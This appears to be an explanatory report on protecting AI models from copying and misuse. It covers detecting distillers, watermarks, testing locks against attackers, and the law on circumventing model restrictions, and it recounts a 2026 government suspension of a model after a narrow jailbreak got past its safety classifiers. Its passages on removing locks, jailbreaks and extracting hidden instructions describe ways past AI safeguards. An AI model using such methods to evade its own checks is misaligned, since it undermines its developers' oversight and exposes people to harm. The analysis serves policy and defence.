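The rarer distillers are, the larger the share of flagged users who are honest. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If the service secretly gave flagged users worse answers, more than nine in ten of the people affected would be honest. A developer can improve that ratio by acting only on strong evidence, but it will then miss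 more distillers.

Secretly altering the answers would be indefensible for the hospital's model. The company could mistake a hospital clearing a backlog for a distiller, and the hospital's radiologists would not know that the readings had become less reliable. The company should openly suspend the account instead. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive, so the most determined copiers may notice altered answers even from a chatbot.

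Sharing information should help most against networks spread over several services, because no single developer sees the whole pattern. It would also pass customers' details between competing companies. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not name anyone to organise the exchange or explain what legal protection participants would have. An article in Just Security argues that the industry's technical defences have proved insufficient, and that the government should impose penalties as well.

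### Watermarks and fingerprints

A company that fails to prevent copying may still want to prove where a suspicious model came from. A watermark is a sign the owner adds on purpose, for example by training the model to fail on images with a hidden pattern. A fingerprint is a trait the model already has, such as its particular mistakes. Shi and colleagues class both as ways to establish ownership after a model is in use, separate from measures that limit access or behaviour.

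To use a fingerprint, the company might collect 50 borderline scans on which unrelated models are equally likely to answer "tumour" or "no tumour". An unrelated model would match the company's model on about 25 of them. If the two models' answers are independent, the chance of 45 or more matches is about one in 475 million. But the answers might not be independent, because a rival could have honestly trained a model with the same weaknesses on scans licensed from the same archive. The company would need to test other models trained on that archive before concluding that the rival had copied its model.

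Attackers can also weaken a watermark. After Hong, Shen and Liu's attack, a watermarked model was only about nine percentage points less accurate on marked images than an ordinary model. With a thousand test images, an owner could show that such a gap was not due to chance, but not easily that the watermark caused it, because an independent model might also be a little worse at recognising those images.

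A clear match proves that one model descends from another, but not who made the copy or whether a contract allowed it. If the company puts a different watermark in each hospital's copy, it can tell which copy leaked, but a thief may have stolen that copy even though the hospital was careful. A distilled copy is harder to trace because it has new weights. It inherits a watermark in the original model's behaviour only if its training happens to teach it that behaviour. The open problems that Shi and colleagues list include resisting attackers who adapt to the method and producing evidence that people can understand.

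An owner can also mark the model's outputs. An image generator might hide the user's account number in every picture, which would help investigators find whoever made a sexual image of someone without their consent. But honest users would lose some anonymity, and someone with the weights could often remove or bypass the marking step.

None of these marks stops a leaked model from working. The clinic across town could run its copy offline for years. To stop it, the company would have to find the copy, gain enough access to test it, and then enforce its contract or other legal rights. Offenders who trade altered image generators on hidden forums have even less to fear from proof of a model's origin.

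### Testing a lock before relying on it

An owner who still wants to distribute the weights should test the lock first. A data licensor can also ask for such a test before accepting the lock as protection for its scans. The test should cover every plausible attacker and give testers the same access those attackers would have.

| Possible attacker | What the testers receive |
|---|---|
| The licensed hospital | The weights and thousands of authorised scans with diagnoses |
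| A clinic with a leaked copy | The weights and labelled scans from another machine |
| A thief without medical data | The weights and any public images |
| A customer of the hosted version | An ordinary account and scans from both machines |

The testers should know exactly how the lock works and lack only its secret key, if it has one. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* lists useful things to allow an attacker who has the weights: inspecting and changing every parameter, fine-tuning or distilling the model, and removing or adding parts. The testers should also design attacks for this particular lock, since older attacks mostly failed against domain locks and attacks designed for those locks worked better.

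The owner should set the pass marks before testing starts. For example, the lock might pass if authorised accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point and no attack undoes more than 20% of the lock within 1,000 GPU-hours. The owner should measure authorised accuracy on slightly noisy scans as well as clean ones.

Suppose the lock reduces accuracy on another machine's scans from 80% to 55%, and the testers' best attack brings it back to 75%. The attack has recovered 20 of the 25 percentage points lost, so it has undone 80% of the lock's effect.

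The testers should then train a new model on the scans they used for the attack. If it reaches 72%, stealing the company's model gained them only three points. That might reassure a company worried about lost sales, but not an archive that supplied its scans on condition that the model would be useless on other machines, because the stolen model still works on them.

Passing a test shows only that these testers couldn't defeat the restriction with the time and computing power they had. SOPHON, for example, looked strong after 20 epochs of fine-tuning but much weaker after 50. The owner should publish or share the limits of the testing with the result.

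The owner also has to repeat the test after updates, because an update can undo a lock, as happened with older key locks. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites a study in which 44% of organisations trying out AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates, often weekly or monthly. A full test every week would be expensive, so the owner could run the best known attacks after each update and bring the testers back for major changes or newly published attacks.

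### Who does a costly attack deter?

If a lock passes because it is expensive to remove, the owner still needs to ask who would pay. Suppose a clinic can adapt an unlocked copy to its scanner for $2,000. Sakamoto and colleagues measured a 6.4-fold increase in computation for DLR-Lock. If the clinic's cost rose by the same factor, it would pay $12,800.

Write v for what the use is worth to the clinic, c for the cost without the lock, and κ for the factor by which the lock multiplies it. If the clinic cares only about money and has no other option, the lock changes its decision when:

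c < v < κc

A clinic that would gain $1,500 would not have adapted the model anyway. One that would gain $5,000 gives up because of the lock. One that would gain $50,000 adapts it despite the lock and is still $37,200 better off.

The lock has less effect if the clinic has other options. If the clinic could train a comparable model for $10,000, it would do that rather than spend $12,800, and strengthening the lock would not protect the model any further. If someone else removes the lock and shares the result, the clinic's cost falls back to $2,000. Cheaper computing also weakens the lock over time. If the cost of breaking it halved every two years, it would fall below $2,000 within six years.

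Evidence after the fact can also raise an attacker's expected cost. If a watermark gives the company a one-in-ten chance of catching the clinic and recovering $100,000, it adds $10,000 to the clinic's expected cost, nearly as much as the lock's $10,800. A watermark adds almost nothing for an attacker the company can't identify or sue.

The same reasoning helps explain why account controls may not stop large-scale distillation. A company trying to catch up with the best models stands to gain so much that it may keep going even if each answer costs several times more.

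### When a hosted service is the better choice

Distributing copies of the weights gives thieves more places to steal them from. Suppose ten hospitals each hold a copy, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the company keeps the only copy on one server with the same yearly risk, the chance is about 10%. But that server would also receive scans from all ten hospitals, so a single break-in could expose many more patients' scans.

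Hosting is the better choice when one leak would do lasting harm. An image generator that can make sexual images of real people is a clear case, because offenders could keep sharing a leaked copy for years. The owner of a hosted generator can refuse requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for everyone at once.

A local copy makes more sense for a hospital with an unreliable connection, especially if a leak would mainly cost the company some licence fees. Patients would suffer more from missing readings than anyone would from the leak. An enclave may suit a hospital that can't send scans off-site but can afford the hardware.

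## Does the law protect a restriction built into a model?

An owner who finds that someone has removed a lock can go to court, but the available claims depend on who removed it and how they came to have the model. Three versions of the hospital example show the differences:

- *Altered inputs.* The hospital has an account with the company's hosted model, which works only on images from one scanner. It buys a second scanner and disguises the new scans so that the model reads them correctly.
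- *Altered licensed copy.* The hospital holds the weights under a licence. Its engineers retrain them so that the model works with both scanners.
- *Unlocked leaked copy.* The clinic across town gets hold of a leaked copy and removes the lock.

The hospital's contract forbids use with any other scanner. The clinic has never dealt with the company and has no contract with it.

### Does copyright cover model weights?

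Copyright claims, the main US law against breaking digital locks, and most open licences all depend on the answer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* treats the question as undecided for generative models.

US copyright covers original works by human authors. Computer programs qualify, but processes and methods of operation do not. A model's owner would argue that its weights are part of a program, which the Copyright Act defines as a set of statements or instructions that bring about a result in a computer. The weights determine how the model turns a scan into a diagnosis, and people chose the network's design, its training data and its settings.

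The argument against copyright protection is that nobody chose the model's weights, because an automatic procedure adjusted them until the error was low. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that weights are largely not copyrightable and that a court could see them as purely functional. This view gets a little support from a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, which held that a copyrightable work must have a human author, as *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports. But the applicant had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide whether engineers who design a training run author the weights it produces.

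Adding a domain lock does little to strengthen the owner's case, because training also produces the lock automatically. Sutton and colleagues build their key lock by editing a few weights by hand, so a person does choose those values, but only to make the lock work.

Even if a court accepted weights as a program, copyright protection would be narrow. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie*, a legal blog post, argues that copyright would not cover a model's functionality, its most valuable feature. The clinic would infringe by copying the weights file, but a rival that trained a new model to behave the same way probably would not. The hospital that only alters the model's inputs copies no weights. The hospital that retrains its licensed copy modifies the weights, which would infringe if they were protected and the licence did not allow changes.

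European owners might instead claim the EU's special database right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that weights qualify. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing lists, that money spent creating data does not count. An owner spends most of its money creating the weights, so this claim looks weak.

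### Section 1201 and domain locks

Congress passed section 1201 of the US copyright statute in 1998, mainly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. The section, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. An owner therefore has to prove that the work is copyrighted, that the lock controls access to it, and that the defendant circumvented the lock without permission.

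The first step is difficult because it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. The company could rely instead on the software that surrounds its model, since the Copyright Office thinks at least some such programs are probably protected. This would not help against the clinic, because, as Henderson and Lemley note, anyone who has the weights can usually write new software to run them without much trouble.

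The access requirement is a bigger obstacle. A measure effectively controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A domain lock does not control access in this sense because it requires none of these things. It spoils the output, but the model still processes any scan, and anyone who holds the weights file can open, copy and inspect it with the lock in place.

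A 2004 case about printer cartridges supports this reading. Lexmark's printers ran only with cartridges whose chips passed a check. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program from its memory.

An owner could answer with a 2010 case about the game World of Warcraft. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Blizzard's anti-cheating software controlled access to the live game world, but not to the code on a player's disk. The owner might argue that a model's accurate readings are like the live game world. But the court was able to treat the game world, with its pictures and sounds, as a copyrighted work in its own right, and a correct diagnosis of a tumour is not a work of that kind.

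The hospital's retraining of a locked copy fits the last step, circumvention, much better, since to circumvent includes to "remove, deactivate, or impair" a measure. The company would probably still lose, because the restriction the hospital removed was not an access control.

Some courts also require a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The federal appeals court for patent cases did so in a 2004 ruling on garage-door openers, but the San Francisco court rejected that condition in the Blizzard case. A hospital that only wants better readings would be better off under the 2004 rule.

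### Why key locks fit better

Encrypting the weights file would give the company a much stronger claim. The statute lists decryption as a form of circumvention, and the Copyright Office calls systems that check passwords or similar credentials a typical example of access control. The secret image patch in Sutton and colleagues' lock is close to such a credential, and so is the hidden mark in some domain locks.

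However, the match is imperfect when the locked weights remain readable. With AdaLoc, for example, the key consists of the weights missing from the distributed copy. If the clinic trains its own replacements, it makes the model work without accessing the weights the company withheld. A judge might see this as bypassing the lock or as building a substitute for part of the model.

According to the 2024 Recommendation, most US district courts that have considered the point hold that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. If courts treated a model's key the same way, a clinic that used a leaked or stolen key might escape section 1201, even though a clinic that worked out how to defeat the lock would not. The company would then need another claim against the first clinic, such as theft of a trade secret.

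Section 1201 also bans trafficking in circumvention tools, including tools that defeat measures protecting a right of the copyright owner, such as the right to make adaptations. A fine-tuning lock fits this wording better than a domain lock does, because it is meant to make modifying the model harder. If weights were protected by copyright, someone who sold a program for reversing DLR-Lock could be liable. This ban covers only trafficking, so a buyer who used the program in private would not breach it.

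### The 2024 decision on jailbreaks

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201's ban on circumvention. For the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative models, and supporters widened the request to include research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, considered only hosted systems because the evidence was about those. She recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the research did not seem to violate section 1201.

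She looked at three kinds of control:

- *Accounts.* A password system is an access control, but a banned researcher who opens a new account is using valid credentials.
- *Rate limits.* These require a user to refrain from sending requests, not to supply anything. Waiting between requests is also closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- *Safeguards.* Output filters, hidden instructions and training towards refusal do not control access, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same processing as any other prompt.

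The hospital that disguises its scans is in a similar position, because the hosted model processes an altered image like any other. Attacks such as Xiang and colleagues' compute the disguise mathematically, so they resemble jailbreaks that add seemingly random text to a prompt. The Register thought those jailbreaks came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that they impaired the safeguards any more than cleverly written prompts did.

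Her remarks on fine-tuning are relevant to the hospital that retrains its own copy. She thought that training a model to refuse was unlikely to be an effective control, partly because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. The company could try to argue that domain locks are different, because they mostly withstood ordinary fine-tuning on authorised data in Hong and colleagues' benchmark. It would still have to explain what the lock gives access to.

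The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It thought a prompt that made a model reveal its hidden instructions would be circumvention. This distinction is sensible because the instructions are text that the user could not otherwise read, and text can be copyrighted. NTIA has also complained that it is generally unclear what counts as a protection measure or as circumvention.

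The Register accepted that the research was probably fair use, but found that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own servers. An exemption could not stop a company from closing an account. She also worried that granting one would imply that similar work without an exemption was illegal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full.

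The interpretation therefore helps researchers but does not give them immunity. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warn that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security, and that other laws may apply. A judge could also disagree with the Register, who described the evidence on several points as thin.

### The next round of exemptions

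The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on new or contested exemptions, 22 February 2027 for opponents' comments and 22 March 2027 for replies. The Office sorted 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair, according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026).

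According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions without a full review, including the one for good-faith security research. The exemption for repairing medical devices must go through the full process because Philips, the industry group AdvaMed and three entertainment associations opposed its renewal.

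The outcome matters more to hospitals that maintain their own scanners than to a hospital that wants to unlock a diagnostic model. The exemption covers only programs that control medical devices, and only for finding faults in a device, maintaining it or repairing it. A hospital that retrains a working model to read images from a second scanner is extending the model's use, which is hard to describe as a repair.

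### European rules on digital locks

EU law has separate rules for computer programs. The 2009 Software Directive requires member states to provide remedies against people who distribute a tool, or possess it for commercial purposes, if its sole intended purpose is to remove or get around a program's technical protection. The provision does not cover the removal itself. The hospital's engineers could probably retrain their copy without breaching this provision, because ordinary training software has many other purposes.

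The Copyright Directive of 2001 applies to works other than computer programs, such as music and films. It protects measures that control the use of a work, such as encryption, and covers both the act of circumventing them and the tools for doing so. To rely on it, the company would have to persuade a court that its weights are a copyrighted work but not a computer program. If the weights are not a computer program or any other copyrighted work, the restriction has no protection under either directive.

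Defendants could also cite a 2024 ruling on Datel, which sold software that let people cheat in Sony's games by changing values the games kept in memory while running. The Court of Justice held that the EU's protection of programs did not cover those values, since they did not allow anyone to reproduce the program. Defendants could argue that weights are also values a program reads as it runs. The comparison is limited because the weights are the main thing the company made, while a game's temporary values are a by-product of play.

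Lawful users of a program in the EU may also observe, study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take this right away. If a model counts as a program, the hospital could use this right to investigate how the model's lock behaves. The right does not clearly extend to retraining the model.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is more promising for the company because it does not require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out. The defendant must also have acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, deception and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering. EU law is similar, though it lets a contract restrict reverse engineering.

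Weights on the company's own server can easily meet this test. But the hospital that alters its inputs never obtains the weights, and learning how a service behaves by using it is normally lawful. The company would have a stronger case if the hospital had extracted something hidden. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had opened an account with someone else's medical credentials and used prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. Its claims were misappropriation of trade secrets, computer misuse, breach of contract and breach of section 1201. The complaint shows which laws an owner will try, but not whether any of the claims is sound.

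The weights can remain a secret if the hospital holds them under a confidentiality agreement. Retraining them for a use the contract forbids could then be misuse of that secret, even if the hospital never shows them to anyone. The company has no such claim if it published the weights for anyone to download, even with a lock.

The clinic is most exposed here. It is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained the copy improperly. The company has to act quickly, though, because secrecy can disappear once a file spreads. In a 2004 case about DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, a California appeals court thought the underlying secret had probably lost its protection because so many websites had posted it. The original thief would still be liable after a leak of that kind, but later users might not be.

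### Computer misuse

The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who enter a computer without authorisation or reach parts of it that are off limits to them. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken this law when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database, although the search broke his department's rules.

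The hospital's position is similar when it sends disguised scans through its own account, because it is allowed to use the service but not for this purpose. The company would have a better case if it had closed the account and the hospital had found another way in, and a strong one if the hospital had used stolen credentials. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people it accused of using customers' stolen keys to produce harmful images with its hosted AI service.

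A law against unauthorised entry to computers gives little protection to a model once a copy has left the developer's computers. A hospital that retrains a licensed copy on its own computer makes no unauthorised entry. Nor does a clinic that runs a leaked copy on its own machine, though whoever broke into the developer's server to take the file would be liable.

### Unfair competition

A Chinese court has gone further to protect weights. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, sued the company behind the camera app B612 for copying the structure and parameters of a model Douyin had built to turn photographs into comic-style pictures. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment in Douyin's favour under the general clause of China's unfair competition law, which requires businesses to act in good faith and follow commercial ethics. Douyin did not need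 a copyright in the parameters, because it had invested in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, which its rival then took.

This reasoning would suit a claim against a clinic that competed with the company by selling readings from a leaked copy. It fits the hospital less well, because the hospital is a customer, not a competitor. The case also concerned copying rather than removing a lock, so a Chinese court would not necessarily object to someone unlocking a lawfully obtained copy.

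American courts are less likely to take this approach. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley argue that this rule weakens many of the claims an owner might bring instead of a copyright claim.

### What a contract can do

*The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, an Indian legal commentary in The Leaflet, calls careful contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. Breach of contract is the company's simplest claim against the hospital. The hospital promised to use one scanner and then used two, so the company does not have to prove that its lock controls access to anything.

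Henderson and Lemley are much less confident about the terms that AI companies attach to public models. Some courts refuse to enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright leaves free to copy. Many users may never have formed a valid contract. Clauses that forbid customers from building competing models could also conflict with competition law. Such clauses were common when Henderson and Lemley wrote. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models, although Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1.

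They also observe that by late 2024 no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. The licences of open image generators generally forbid sexual images of people who have not consented, yet no developer had sued the offenders. The San Francisco City Attorney had sued website operators over such images. OpenEvidence brought a contract claim against Pathway soon afterwards, so the observation is out of date, but a single lawsuit does not show that the terms are enforceable.

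There are good answers to part of this argument. In 1996, a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. A federal appeals court in New York took the opposite view in 2022, when the website Genius sued Google over copied song lyrics. The wording of the promise may decide which approach applies. Federal law is more likely to override a promise not to copy or modify the weights, which closely resembles the rights copyright gives an author, than a promise not to use the model with another scanner, which resembles none of those rights. The hospital also signed a negotiated contract, which is much harder to escape than a page of terms that few users read.

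The company may not recover much money even if it wins. Contract damages normally put the company where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. Suppose a licence for a second scanner costs $50,000 a year, and the hospital used the unlocked model with that scanner for 18 months. The company would claim $75,000. The hospital could reply that it would have left the second scanner unconnected rather than pay, in which case the company lost nothing. The contract can avoid this argument by fixing a sum in advance, if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. The company can also ask a court to order the hospital to stop the use, or end the licence.

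None of this binds the clinic, because it made no promise. The company would have to show that the clinic knowingly persuaded the hospital to break one, or use another kind of claim. Henderson and Lemley conclude that owners should rely more on technical measures than on doubtful terms, and that legislators should define and forbid harmful uses directly. But if a technical lock fails, the owner may have no better claim than the contract gave.

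### When the licence does not travel with the model

Licence restrictions often disappear as people pass models on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. When developers used a model in an application, the application's licence omitted the model's restrictive clauses 35.5% of the time.

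The same thing happens when developers adapt one another's models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 162 types of licence on the site and a general drift towards looser terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the agreement, which forbids sexually explicit uses. Some developers nevertheless change the terms when they share an adapted model. The paper found developers replacing non-commercial licences with the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, including sale. The paper suggests that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of a lawsuit. Carelessness is another possible reason, since licence labels don't show why developers changed them.

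Whether a restriction binds later users depends on whether copyright covers the model's weights. Suppose a company publishes a model for research only, a developer wrongly relabels it as free for any use, and a clinic downloads that version in good faith. If copyright covers the weights, the clinic infringes it even without knowing, because the developer had no right to give permission. Otherwise, the developer may have broken a contract, but the clinic has no obligation to the company.

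### What a data licensor can claim

The archive's clearest claim is against the company, because the company made it a promise in return for the scans. The archive cannot normally enforce the company's contract with the hospital. To avoid this problem, it could insist, before supplying any scans, that every customer contract repeat the restriction and give the archive a right to enforce it, but that right would not extend to the clinic.

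A copyright claim against the clinic could succeed, but probably not one based on medical scans. The Copyright Office's registration manual lists X-ray, ultrasound and MRI images as examples of mechanical output that the Office will not register. A photo library would have a much stronger claim. It could argue that the weights contain copies of its photographs, so anyone who copies the model copies them too.

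US law has not settled whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the Copyright Act's definition of a copy does not resolve the question. A work would at least have to be fixed in the weights, meaning that someone could reliably reproduce it from them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that how much a model memorises varies with the model, the book and even the part of the book. A licensor would therefore need evidence that the model in question had memorised the licensor's own works. American courts have also not settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, as Giella notes.

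European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproduced in the models themselves. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs, because the model did not store them. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal. The Munich court considered the status of model weights again in July 2026, in a case about the music generator Suno.

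If a model's weights can be copies of the works it memorised, adding a lock does not cure the infringement. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, argues this about filters that stop a model from showing memorised works, because the works remain in the file and someone with the right technique can recover them. By the same reasoning, removing a domain lock would not create a new copy of the library's pictures, but copying the model would.

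*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that distributing such a model would mean distributing copies of the works in it, and that a court might order people to destroy the model. The library could then take legal action against the company, the hospital and the clinic, even though it had a contract only with the company. The library's licence would protect the company and its customers only as far as it allowed them to copy and share the pictures.

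The table shows the company's claims, assuming that the clinic knows its copy was leaked.

| Route | Hospital alters inputs to a hosted model | Hospital alters a licensed copy | Clinic unlocks a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | No copying of weights | Possible if weights are protected and the licence forbids changes | Strong if weights are protected |
| Section 1201, domain lock | Probably no claim | Weak, because the lock does not control access | Weak for the same reason |
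| Section 1201, encrypted or key-locked weights | Possible if the hospital breaks the login system | Better, if weights are protected | Better, but using a leaked key may not count |
| EU rules on digital locks | Weak | Mostly limited to tools if the model is a program | Mostly limited to tools if the model is a program |
| Trade secrets | Weak unless the hospital extracts something hidden | Good if the contract requires secrecy | Good until the file spreads widely |
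| Computer misuse | Weak with a valid account | None on the hospital's own machine | Only against whoever broke in |
| Unfair competition | Weak | Weak | Possible in China if the clinic competes with the company |
| Contract | Good, but damages may be small | Good, but damages may be small | None |

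## What can regulators require, and who answers for an altered model?

A regulator can act simply because a restriction has failed or might fail, while an owner who sues must prove a private wrong, such as a broken promise or a stolen secret. In June 2026, the US government acted on this basis against Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, and customers lost access to it for almost three weeks.

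### One model, two sets of restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic gave Mythos, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts, so a user who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have that ability too.

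Anthropic hosted both models, so outsiders could only query them. Its main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A jailbreak might therefore get past the classifiers without giving the user anything dangerous.

Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock many kinds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

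### The order of 12 June

Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service. On Thursday 11 June it called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

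Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

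Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Why did the government act?

The official reason in Lutnick's letter was that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. People involved have given other, conflicting accounts.

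David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). In a statement on the day of the order, before Sacks gave this account, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

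The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*).

Some critics suspected retaliation because Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the label. Brown asks in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* why weaknesses too dangerous for citizens of allied countries would be safe in American hands. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

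The jailbreak was probably at least part of the real reason for the order. Amazon's warning came the day before it, and government specialists then spent more than two weeks examining the safeguards. Hostility towards Anthropic could also have made officials quicker to choose a severe remedy. The claim about Chinese access is much weaker, since nobody has published evidence for it.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

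Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the weaknesses.

Security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by 14 June, and the number later passed 80. Stamos said Fable could produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a weakness is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide what to repair. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from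 defenders while attackers kept comparable ones.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the researchers had asked only what an ordinary defender would ask. If she is right, blocking the behaviour makes the model less useful for the work it was meant to support.

These objections are convincing about what the researchers obtained, but less so about what they might have obtained with more time. A narrow jailbreak may lead to a broader one, and officials couldn't know on the Friday how far this one went. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A short pause would have given both sides time to run the comparison with other models, which was the most useful evidence in the dispute.

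Anthropic's broader objection was that a standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop all releases by leading developers if applied to everyone, because every safeguard in the industry has this weakness. Sacks described a demand to fix one jailbreak, and none of the officials quoted in these accounts publicly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. But if any newly discovered bypass can trigger a recall, a developer can be sure of keeping its model on the market only if no bypass exists.

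### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Anthropic then made further changes.

On 26 June, Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable stayed in place. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the less restricted model, came back first because the government could name everyone who would use it.

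Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards. The letter allows the department to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

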